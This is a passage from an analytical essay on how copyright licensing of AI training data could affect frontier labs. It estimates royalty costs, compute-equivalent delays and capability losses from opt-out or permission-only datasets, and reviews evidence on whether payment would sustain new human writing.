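The lower rates have a precedent in the 2% that radio stations pay for recorded music, which India's committee cited. The highest rate also has some basis. In 2024 GEMA, the German music society, proposed a licence under which providers of generative AI would pay 30% of their net income from it. GEMA had in mind music generators, which train mostly on its members' songs. A general-purpose model also learns from books, news and code, whose owners would want a share too, so a government could hardly give each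 group 30%.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, according to Mowshowitz. A 5% royalty would take nearly half of that, and a 20% royalty would turn it into a loss, which would force the company to raise prices, find more capital or cut spending.

A royalty on revenue is a smaller share of costs for labs that spend far more than they earn. A 5% royalty on OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have been about $650 million, less than 2% of its total costs.

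### The cost of writing it all again

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what developers would have to pay people to write their training sets from scratch, which it calls the replacement cost. The estimate is based only on the number of words, because developers rarely disclose what kinds of text they use.

They deliberately keep the estimate low. The imaginary workers type 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That gives

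cost per word = $3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) ≈ $0.0021.

At this rate, the 11.25 trillion words in a 15-trillion-token training set would cost about $24 billion. Kandpal and Raffel applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. The text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. They conclude that paying the writers should be the largest expense in building a model.

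Writing costs far more in practice than the paper assumes. At its assumed rates, a worker would finish a novel in 1.6 days for $150, and writing the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560. The publisher spent $32 million on the encyclopaedia's fifteenth edition, not counting printing.

Even so, the $24 billion measures labour and is not a forecast of what licences would cost. The work is already done, and most of the writers did it for other reasons, such as a salary, book royalties or because they enjoyed arguing on Reddit. Someone who has already written a blog post loses nothing if a model trains on it, unless the model competes with them, so they might accept a few cents. A novelist with a loyal readership might want far more than $150. The price depends on what each side could do without the deal, which has little to do with how long the text took to type.

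Many labs can also use the same text. If five of them split the $24 billion equally, each would pay $4.8 billion, and the writers would still receive the full wage. Splitting the cost matters a great deal when using Kandpal and Raffel's figure to predict delay, but it doesn't weaken their argument, which is about what developers owe writers.

The comparison with compute has also changed since Kandpal and Raffel made it. They compared the cost of the text with the cost of a single training run, which for GPT-4 was in the tens of millions of dollars. Labs now spend far more, partly because they run many experiments for each model they release and serve huge numbers of users. Anthropic's compute costs $40 billion a year, so $24 billion equals about seven months of it. Compute spending may keep gaining on the cost of text. Kandpal and Raffel cite an estimate that training sets double every eight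 months, or grow 2.8 times a year, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year.

### From money to time

The earlier formula for levies also converts these fees into time. If fees always take a fraction f of a compute budget that grows by a factor g each year, the lab reaches the budget it would have had at time t only D years later, when

(1 − f) × gᵗ⁺ᴰ = gᵗ, so D = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln g.

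The delay depends on how fast the budget grows, because a lab that quadruples its spending each year makes up a loss sooner than one that doubles it. If a charge takes the same share of the budget every year, the lab stays the same number of days behind.

You's estimates give two values for g, 4 for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI. A third value, 2.5, comes from Epoch AI's figure for yearly growth in the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. It would be the relevant rate if labs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

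| Share of the compute budget lost | Growth of 4 times a year | Growth of 3 times a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 days | 17 days | 20 days |
| 20% | 59 days | 74 days | 89 days |
| 50% | 6 months | 7.6 months | 9.1 months |

Even a fee that took half of the compute budget would delay the lab by less than a year. The delays are short because compute spending is growing fast, and they would be much longer if that growth stopped.

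It also matters which compute the lab gives up. Some of it serves customers and brings in revenue, so a sensible company would protect that part and cut research. By Epoch AI's figures, about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. If that share hasn't changed, research and training now take about $24 billion of the current $40 billion, which matches Kandpal and Raffel's figure only by coincidence. The table below applies the formula to the three royalty rates, assuming growth of four times a year.

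| Royalty on revenue | Yearly charge | Delay if all compute shrinks equally | Delay if only research compute shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.7 billion | 4 days | 7 days |
| 5% | $3.4 billion | 23 days | 40 days |
| 20% | $13.4 billion | 3.5 months | 7 months |

The last column is the better guide to frontier capability if the lab has to pay out of its existing budget. By that measure, a royalty in the low single digits causes a delay of days or weeks, and only a rate near those of the music business causes a delay of many months.

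Unlike a royalty, a fixed annual fee would cause less delay as a developer's spending grows. If Anthropic paid $4.8 billion every year for the right to use existing text, that would be 12% of this year's compute spending, and the formula gives a delay of about five weeks. If its compute spending then quadrupled, the same fee would be 3% of that spending, and the delay would shrink to about eight days. Owners would presumably respond by asking for a share of revenue instead, or for short contracts.

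### Why the delay could be shorter

The formula assumes that every dollar paid to owners comes out of compute spending, but Anthropic could pay from savings for a while. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. A year of the 5% royalty would use less than 3% of the remaining money.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has money to spare for licensing. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. Its cash covers less than a third of that $448 billion, and it has told investors that it needs significant revenue growth to meet its obligations.

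Analysts disagree about whether labs can keep raising the money they need. In August, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argued, using Anthropic as its example, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Two months later, *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among the lenders financing the boom. The large cloud companies, which build many of the data centres, have less spare cash than they used to. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a projection that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

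If Hutcheson is right, investors would probably cover a fee of a few billion dollars a year and research would barely slow. If Hoffman is right, the fee would have to come from the same limited funds as chips, and the delays in the tables are closer to the truth. A 1% royalty doesn't look like much of a burden for Anthropic in either case, because it is small compared with the ordinary uncertainty in the company's plans.

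A shortage of chips would also soften the effect. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and chip factories also take time to expand. While supply is fixed, labs bid against one another for chips. If they all had to pay a royalty, each would bid a little less, and the same labs would get about as many chips as before at a lower price. Part of the royalty would then come out of the profits of chip makers and cloud companies. The shortage would soften the effect less if foreign labs escaped the royalty, since they could outbid the labs that pay it.

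Anthropic's recent purchases suggest that it is short of compute. TMTPost reports that $5 billion of its third-quarter compute bill was for short-term contracts, which cost considerably more than multi-year contracts for the same capacity. A lab needing to save money would drop its most expensive compute first. If short-term capacity costs twice the normal price, cutting $3.4 billion of it loses only as much compute as $1.7 billion buys at the normal price, so the delay is about half as long as it would be if the lab cut $3.4 billion of normally priced compute.

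Better methods shorten the delay further. If researchers get three times as much capability from each chip every year while spending grows fourfold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and the delay from a 5% loss falls from 14 days to under 8. But much of the research behind those methods also needs compute, so the delay would shrink by less than this.

If text had a price per word, developers would also look for ways to use less of it. Kandpal and Raffel cite experiments in which a model trained on the same text four times did almost as well as one trained only on new text. A lab that did this could license a quarter of the words, and the $24 billion would fall to $6 billion. Kandpal and Raffel suggest that researchers work out how to divide a fixed budget between data and compute, much as they already do when dividing a fixed amount of compute between model size and the amount of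 text.

### Why the delay could be longer

A fee might slow the budget's growth as well as using up part of it. Investors who expect royalties to rise, or who dislike the legal uncertainty, may put in less money each year. Anthropic already lists copyright among the risks to its investors, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), from a newsletter about AI lawsuits.

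If the budget grows by a smaller factor h each year instead of g, a milestone that the lab would have reached after t years slips by

D(t) = t × (ln g / ln h − 1).

If annual growth fell from 4x to 3.8x, a milestone three years away would slip by about six weeks, and one five years away by about ten. So even a small loss of investor confidence could eventually set the lab back more than a 5% royalty would, because the delay it causes would keep growing, unlike the royalty's.

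Growth in compute will probably slow at some point anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI chips because other companies still use most of them. Epoch AI expects the top labs to take a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as total chip production. A loss would then take longer to make up. If compute grew 2.5 times a year, a 20% royalty that fell entirely on research compute would set a lab back by almost eleven months instead of seven.

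The largest uncertainty under consent licensing is how much owners would charge once developers could not lawfully train without their consent. A lab could leave out almost any single archive and start training, but it would find it much harder to leave out a whole class of works whose owners bargained together.

If losing every scientific journal made a model only as good as one trained with 10% less compute, Anthropic could make up the loss by buying about 11% more compute, for $4.4 billion a year. It would pay the journals no more than that, but publishers could ask for any amount up to it. By comparison, Informa and Wiley got about $115 million a year in total from all their AI customers in the deals above. If a model learns something from journals that extra compute cannot replace, the price of compute doesn't limit what publishers can ask.

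## How much capability depends on unlicensed works

A lab can buy more compute to replace what it loses, but it may find no substitute for text it is not allowed to use. Researchers can estimate how much a body of text contributes to capability by training the same model with and without it. Nobody has published such an experiment at frontier scale, where a training run costs too much to repeat just for comparison. The published experiments use much smaller models, and their results depend heavily on whether the researchers removed only the works whose owners objected or everything they lacked permission to use.

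### Leaving out works whose owners object

The data compliance gap comes from *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025). They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling when the page was first copied. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models on 100 billion tokens each, one with the blocked sites and one without. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

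The model trained on everything averaged 42.5 on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the filtered model averaged 42.8. Without one of those tests, the filtered model would be 0.3 points behind, so the two models are probably equally good.

The researchers also tried removing 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had objected. That took out about another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6. One reason for the tiny effect is that blogs and other sites repost news articles. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with a page from the New York Times, and after filtering, 0.267% still did. A blogger who reposts an article has no right to license it, so strict consent licensing would cover those copies too. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how a model would perform with no copies of the articles in its training data.

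The clearest loss was in medicine, where several large publishers and health sites block crawlers. Fan and colleagues took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with and without the blocked medical sites. Restoring those sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. These scores often move by about a point for no clear reason, so the benefit is probably real but small. Restoring blocked news sites, or blocked maths and science sites, made no consistent difference.

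Tests on small models may understate how much a large model would lose from filtering, because small models cannot hold much detail. One test used 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles. The unfiltered model got 28.9% right and the filtered one 27.5%, when guessing would earn 25%. GPT-4o got 89.8% without being shown the articles. Because both small models scored close to chance, the gap between them cannot show how much a large model would lose.

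*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) describes a much bigger demonstration, in which two models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens under the same opt-out rule. The filter removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. The larger model is useful but well behind Llama 3.3, a Meta model of the same size. It scored 61.8 against 71.6 on knowledge, 60.0 against 85.7 on coding, and 51.6 against 68.6 on maths.

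The opt-outs probably explain little of that gap. About 40% of Apertus's pretraining text is not in English, and most of its rivals had reinforcement learning for maths and code, which Apertus lacked. But the team did not train an unfiltered version of Apertus, so nobody knows exactly how much the opt-outs reduced its performance.

The team did run a controlled test on post-training. They trained a partly finished 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on a public set of example answers, then repeated the training without the examples that had restrictive or unclear licences. The average score over 13 tests fell from 0.466 to 0.435. Almost all of the drop came from two versions of MMLU, an exam covering school and university subjects. The average on the other eleven tests was 0.455 without the filter and 0.456 with it. The model may have lost practice with the exam's format more than knowledge.

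These small losses also depend on what counts as an objection. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that robots.txt and similar measures fully block about 5% of C4, a widely used web dataset, while websites' terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of it. If a court treated those terms as objections, developers would lose far more than 8% of their text. Cloudflare's default blocking began after January 2025, so a filter applied today would presumably remove more.

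### Using only works with permission

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of text that is either in the public domain or under a licence that allows any use. The text comes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, code, Wikipedia and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Under consent licensing, developers could keep using all of it without asking anyone.

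The dataset contains very little of the open web, though. The team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with a suitable Creative Commons licence and checked the largest sites by hand. Filtering left 58 gigabytes, or about 15 billion tokens. FineWeb, a general dataset built from the same archive without regard to licences, has about 15 trillion. So roughly a thousandth of the usable web comes with clear permission in advance. More owners would agree if asked, but asking them is the most expensive part of licensing.

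The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The table compares them with Meta's Llama models of the same size and training length, and with Qwen3, a newer and slightly larger Chinese model.

| | Comma, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 1, 1 trillion | Comma, 2 trillion | Llama 2, 2 trillion | Qwen3 8B, 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
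| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 94.5 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |

Comma matches Llama on average because its strengths offset its weaknesses. It is better at exam questions and much better at code, which programmers often publish under open licences, but worse at predicting how a description of an everyday activity continues. Kandpal and colleagues cite research linking this last test to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the Common Pile.

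Llama 1 and 2 were both released in 2023. The better Comma model scored about 14 points lower on average than Qwen3, released in 2025, and solved fewer than half as many of the programming problems. The team warns that this comparison is unreliable, because Qwen3 trained on 18 times as much text.

Comma's makers did not have enough data to train it on 36 trillion tokens without heavy repetition. After filtering, their dataset held only about 460 billion different tokens, so they repeated the best sources six times to reach one trillion. For the two-trillion model they repeated some sources up to 16 times, and each repetition helps less than the last. The Common Corpus of Langlais and colleagues is larger, with about two trillion open tokens in many languages. They trained models of 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters on it, and they write that it is currently large enough only for small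 models.

A smaller experiment in the Common Pile study gives a fairer comparison of quality. The researchers trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The open text scored 40.8 on average, FineWeb scored 43.7, and OSCAR, a web dataset with much lighter filtering, scored 40.9. Filtering unlicensed text carefully therefore made about as much difference to the score as using open text instead of FineWeb. However, no dataset ran short at 28 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't test the scarcity that would trouble a frontier lab most.

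GPT-NL is much closer to consent licensing in practice. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, runs the project with public-sector partners, and they use only public-domain, openly licensed or public-sector material and works whose owners have signed an agreement. News publishers opened the archives of more than 30 titles. TNO expected these archives to double its high-quality Dutch text (*Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL*, 2025).

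GPT-NL's early results are poor. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* compares it with the smaller Apertus model on Dutch tests of grammar, reading, summarising and factual knowledge. Apertus scored higher on all four, although its makers did not design it especially for Dutch. On factual knowledge, where guessing scores about zero, Apertus scored 41.46 and GPT-NL barely beat guessing.

This is not a controlled comparison, as Wolters Kluwer acknowledges. Apertus was trained on more text and a different mix of it, and GPT-NL had not yet had its instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. GPT-NL's developers also left out Wikipedia, even though a consent-licensing law would allow it. Edwin Rijgersberg, a former project leader, took the scores from a technical document that TNO published in late 2025. TNO describes the model more favourably. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands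 moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that the project's research manager, Frank Brinkkemper, said GPT-NL was better at summarising than older models such as GPT-3. TNO's progress report, *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), says that its first customers are trying the model out.

In the experiments, an opt-out rule removed 8% of the English text and barely reduced capability, whereas a rule that required permission removed nearly all of the web, and the losses ranged from a few points to most of a model's factual knowledge. Comma did reasonably well on open text alone, so asking permission does not inevitably produce a model as weak as GPT-NL. Language probably explains part of the difference between the two, since English has a huge stock of open science, law and code and Dutch has far less. Consent licensing would therefore probably do more harm to models for smaller languages.

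### What books and newspapers add

A lab might also lose access to one kind of work, such as books whose publishers bargain together. Norway's culture ministry commissioned an experiment to find out what such works contribute, so that it could decide how to compensate authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment.

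The team trained one model with 7 billion parameters on 40 billion words, mostly web pages, code, government reports and older books. They trained another on 82 billion words, including nearly half a million books and a large newspaper archive from Norwegian publishers. Training used the same total number of tokens for both, and the second model scored 6.73% higher on average over 28 tasks.

To find out which works helped, the researchers trained the first model further on one kind at a time. Newspapers raised its average by 6.37% and non-fiction books by 3.22%. Fiction lowered it by 1.40%, but none of the tests measured creative writing, and the model trained on fiction produced more varied text.

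The benefit almost disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mostly on English. They suggest that Mistral 7B may already have been trained on so much text that more made little difference, or that its training data may have included similar copyrighted works. In the second case, the books would only look dispensable because the model had already been trained on others like them. Mistral has not published its training data, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

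After seeing the results, some owners objected to the public release of models trained on their newspapers. The team removed about a billion words and trained again, and the new models did about as well as the old ones. In the case brought by Kadrey and the other writers, an expert witness hired by Meta said that a single book changed the test scores of Meta's model by less than 0.06%, which was no different from noise.

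Those tests measure general ability, whereas *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) measures what models retain from particular books. The study took short passages from 12,916 books, hid the name of a character or place in each, and asked commercial models to fill it in. About half of the books were in Books3, a pirate collection. Simply comparing the two groups might mislead, because popular books are more likely to be in such a collection and people also discuss them more online. The study therefore used differences in publication year. Books3 contains many books from 2011 to 2014 and few from after 2018, and a book's exact year should have little other effect on a model's answers once popularity is taken into account.

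Including a book in Books3 raised accuracy on that book by 2.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2.3 for GPT-4o, from averages between about 11% and 12%. The effect was smaller for Claude, Gemini and a large Llama model, and a small Llama model showed none. It was larger for less popular books, which have fewer summaries and reviews online that a model could learn from instead.

Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that filling in a hidden name tests memorisation and reveals "almost nothing" about whether a model is good at translating, summarising or reasoning. That is right about general ability, and the 21% to 23% relative gains in the paper are easy to misread as a better model. The result does matter for users who ask about obscure books, because a model trained only on other texts may be unable to answer. *Stacked from One* (2026) offers slightly broader evidence. It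 reports that a model predicted text less accurately after further training without Books3, and suggests this may be because professional writers produce clear, well-organised text.

### Whether progress still depends on published text

All of these experiments concern pretraining or simple post-training on examples. Since late 2024, many of the largest gains have come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems and code. This training needs problems and a checker, but very little new prose.

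In January 2025 DeepSeek isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by applying it to a pretrained model without first showing the model any worked examples. The model's score on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training improved results on some maths and science tests as much as a very roughly tenfold increase in compute would. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

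But DeepSeek started with a model already trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens, which the company described as web pages and e-books. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what models learn in pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first try, but that the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of tries. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and found that it could solve some problems that the original never solved in any number of tries. Neither result suggests that a lab could skip pretraining.

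Synthetic data can replace some pretraining text. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters. About 40% of its training mixture was synthetic, and another 15% was web pages that a model had rewritten. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Microsoft did not train Phi-4 on whole copyrighted books. Phi-4 scored 56.1 on graduate-level science questions, beating the 50.6 scored by GPT-4o, which had generated much of Phi-4's training data.

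On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4. Phi-4's small size explains much of the gap, since Qwen 2.5, an ordinary model of the same size, scored only 5.4. Still, synthetic text seems much better for teaching a model to reason than for giving it broad factual knowledge.

Rewriting a text can help a model learn the facts in it, but the lab needs the original. The Chinese company Moonshot reported in 2025 that a model scored 23.8 on SimpleQA after training on the same Wikipedia text ten times, and 28.9 after training on ten different rewritings of it. A lab with a licence for one good encyclopedia could get more out of it this way.

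Users supply another kind of data. In September 2025 the code editor Cursor reported that it had retrained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. That is a large improvement in one product, but Cursor did not show that the model got better at anything else.

Labs also pay specialists to write problems, solutions and marking guides. By October 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits them, was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. The clearest measurement of what such work achieves dates from 2022, when OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on demonstrations and ratings from about 40 contractors. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The contractors mainly taught the model to use what it had already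 learned from published text.

No leading lab has published a breakdown of how much each source contributes to its newest model. The sources also interact, since a better pretrained model gains more from reinforcement learning. Pretraining was still improving in November 2025, when Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, said it had contributed a drastic jump between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. That jump could have come from better filtering or a larger model as well as from more text. Recent gains in maths and coding probably owe a great deal to data that labs make or buy, but the evidence that labs could do without the original stock of human writing is much weaker.

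### Models that learn from other models

Labs usually get synthetic data from models trained on unlicensed works, so a new model trained on that data picks up some of what the earlier models learned from those works.

Training on another model's outputs can transfer a great deal of capability. DeepSeek used its finished reasoning model to help produce 800,000 example answers, then trained smaller models on them, a method called distillation. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the AIME math exam. The same Qwen model scored only 47.0% when trained with reinforcement learning instead.

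It is unclear whether mandatory licensing would stop developers from training on text generated by models that were trained on unlicensed works. Kandpal and colleagues left AI-written text out of the Common Pile because it is unsettled whether the output of such models can carry an open licence. A rule against training on copyrighted works without permission would not obviously cover this output, which often has no copyright owner in the United States and usually doesn't reproduce anyone's book.

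Suppose consent licensing takes effect in January 2028. A lab keeps the model it finished in 2027 and uses it to write millions of explanations, stories and worked problems. In 2029 it trains a new model on those, along with licensed and open text. A novel in the old model's training data may have some influence on the new model, although the lab never copied the novel again. With this loophole, the lab might lose fairly little of the knowledge already in its models. It would lose more knowledge of later events. The 2027 model could not supply the results of a 2029 drug trial, so the lab would have to license an account of them or let the new model look them up.

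Legislators could close the loophole by treating a model as if it had trained on everything its teachers trained on. This rule would be far harsher, because labs use existing models to grade answers, choose web pages and write practice tasks, and they might have to replace all of those models at once. It would also be hard to obey, because AI-written text has spread across the web. DeepSeek found that some of the ordinary web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A developer could license such a page from its owner and still break the rule by training on it.

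Under a statutory licence, the lab could use both old models and new text, and its use of synthetic data would affect only the fee.

### Converting lost data into lost time

A loss of data becomes a delay if we ask how much extra compute would make up for it. If a model trained on permitted text needs k times as much compute to match one trained on everything, the earlier delay formula becomes

D = ln k / ln g,

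where g is again the yearly growth in compute.

Opt-outs removed about 8% of the English text. If that reduced capability as much as losing 8% of the compute, k would be 1/0.92, or about 1.09, and the delay at fourfold growth would be about 22 days. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that for general knowledge the delay was closer to zero.

For open text alone, the Comma experiments allow a rough estimate. FineWeb's lead in the controlled test was 2.9 points. Doubling Comma's training from one to two trillion tokens doubled the compute and raised its average by 2.7 points. Making up 2.9 points would then take slightly more than one doubling:

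k = 2^(2.9/2.7) ≈ 2.1.

At fourfold growth, that is a delay of 6.4 months. If better methods also triple every year what each chip can achieve, the delay falls to 3.6 months. This calculation mixes two sets of tests and two sizes of model, so it gives only a rough idea of the delay's scale.

It also assumes that the lab always has more text to train on, which is doubtful under consent licensing. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula for a model's loss, L, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

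L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Tᵝ.

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants found by experiment. A larger model shrinks the middle term, and more text shrinks the last one. If the text runs out at T tokens, the loss cannot fall below E + B/Tᵝ, however much the lab spends on chips.

To see how near that limit might be, suppose a lab trains only on the two trillion tokens of the Common Corpus and uses them four times. If repeated tokens are as useful as new ones, it has the equivalent of eight trillion tokens. With constants that Epoch AI researchers re-estimated in 2024, its loss stays at least 0.040 above E, however large its model. A lab with unlimited text and 10²⁷ operations of compute, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, would get to 0.042 above E. The restricted lab could only just match that, and only with an enormous model. It could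 not match a run with twice as much compute, however much compute it used itself, and the formula for D would have no solution.

This is a warning more than a forecast, because the researchers fitted the formula to models thousands of times smaller than today's, and it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A real lab would also buy archives and rewrite its text. But the calculation shows that a lab can make up for a small loss of quality with a few months' growth in compute, while a shortage of text requires another source of data.

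The delay would also vary between capabilities. Programming looks the least exposed, because there is plenty of open code, Comma was already better at it than Llama, and reinforcement learning works well on it. If progress in AI depends increasingly on models that write code and run experiments, programming's low exposure would limit the delay at the frontier. Medicine is more exposed, because no program can check a fact about a rare disease that a model has never read, and a few publishers own many of the journals likely to contain it.

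## Whether payment would keep new data coming

The estimates so far assume a fixed supply of human writing. But if payment kept people writing, a licensing rule that cost the labs money at first might speed them up in the long run.

Only payment for new works could directly encourage people to produce more data, and Peukert thinks only new works justify a payment. The historical evidence mostly supports this. When Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. But when Britain in 1814 and the United States in 1998 lengthened existing copyrights, prices rose and few if any extra works appeared. Fees for old works could still help if authors live on the money while writing their next book. Peukert thinks legislators could feasibly apply a statutory licence to future works alone. Developers would then pay nothing for the text they already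 hold.

### What artists did when AI arrived

In 2020 Unsplash, a site where photographers give their pictures away, released a dataset of 25,000 of them for companies to use in AI research. Peukert and four colleagues found that photographers with pictures in the dataset then uploaded about 20% less than those without. Everyone on the site later faced the same competition from image generators, so the gap probably reflects a reaction to the training itself. Its size is less certain, since an earlier version of the study, cited by Lin (2024) in *Hiding From Generative AI*, put the fall at 40%.

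Lin's own study looks at DeviantArt, an online gallery that launched an image generator called DreamUp in November 2022 and by default put every artwork on the site into the training data. Lin compared 4,388 digital artists who did not use AI with 559 makers of things like jewellery and dolls, which an image generator cannot easily replace. Relative to the craft makers, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works after the launch. But when Lin checked the Instagram accounts of 1,467 of these artists, there was no comparable fall. The digital artists were apparently keeping work off DeviantArt rather than making less of it. Payment might bring those works back within months, but it would take much longer to replace works that were never made.

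Some artists seem to react to competition more than to training. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, after another company launched the NovelAI image generator in October 2022. It compared illustrators with comic artists, who faced less competition because the generator struggled to keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1%, and by 14.3% among those who linked to pages where they earned money. Illustrators cut back more if AI users had posted heavily about the fictional worlds they usually drew. The most prolific 1% also cut back more than others, so Kim and colleagues suspect that studies of popular artists, such as Lin's, overstate the average effect.

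*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) reports a similar pattern at a stock image marketplace that began accepting AI-made images. Total production rose by 136%, but production of images made without AI fell by 15% and sales of those images fell by 28%.

A training royalty would have to be large enough to replace what an illustrator's lost customers used to pay her, because it would not bring them back. None of these studies measured what creators do when developers pay them, so the evidence that contributions can fall is much stronger than the evidence that money would restore them. The studies are also about pictures, while frontier language models learn mostly from text.

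### The decline of Stack Overflow

Programmers' questions and answers are closer to what frontier models need. Stack Overflow's users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014 and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

ChatGPT clearly contributed to Stack Overflow's decline. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those sites. But the decline had started around 2014 (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Stack overflow is almost dead*), and many programmers disliked the site's strict moderation.

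Most of the remaining users have left since then. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports that the site received 78% fewer questions in December 2025 than a year earlier, as programmers turned to assistants inside their code editors. Their questions now go to AI companies, which can learn from them if users allow it, so a lab with many users may gain data that the public web loses.

The theoretical paper *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* gives a reason for optimism about the supply of new data. If AI supplies contributions like those it learned from, people who care about a shared resource have more reason to make the contributions that take more effort. Counting Stack Overflow questions can't show whether this happened there, because a count doesn't measure how hard the questions were.

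### Peukert's model

Peukert built a mathematical model for the European Parliament in December 2025 to compare copyright rules. In the model, the most that any user would pay for AI, A, depends on how many works exist, what share of them developers may use, and how fresh they are:

A = σᵞ × S × μᵐ, where μ = F/(λS), up to a maximum of 1.

S is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of it that developers may use. F is the number of new works each period, and λ is the fraction of the stock that goes out of date each period. μ measures how far the new works make up for this ageing. The exponent γ sets how much missing works matter, and m sets how much stale works matter. Peukert uses 2.88 for γ and 0.5 for m.

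Suppose the stock is 1,000 works and 1.5% of them go out of date each period. Fifteen new works would be needed each period to replace them. If creators make only twelve, μ is 0.8, and A falls by about 11% because the square root of 0.8 is 0.89.

Peukert assumes that without payment the number of new works would fall by 21%, the estimate from Unsplash. A royalty on AI sales can pay for the missing works. The body that collects it keeps a tenth for its costs and spends the rest on new works until μ is back to 1. A higher royalty would only raise prices, so the best rate is the lowest one that funds enough new works to keep μ at 1.

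The table shows Peukert's results for the United States. Welfare means the combined benefit to users, AI firms and creators, minus the cost of making the extra works and running the scheme.

| Rule | Works developers may use | Money for new works | Welfare per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | All | Yes | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market, where owners must agree | Those that owners license | Yes | $84.6 billion |
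| Free exception | All | No | $79.8 billion |
| Free exception with opt-out | All except those withdrawn | No | $73.9 billion |

Under the statutory licence, users get $96.7 billion of the total, because most of them value AI far above its price. Creators receive about $2.2 billion, but all but $3 million of that covers the cost of the extra works. The licensing market would leave them $32.2 billion, so they have reason to prefer it.

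### How large the royalty is

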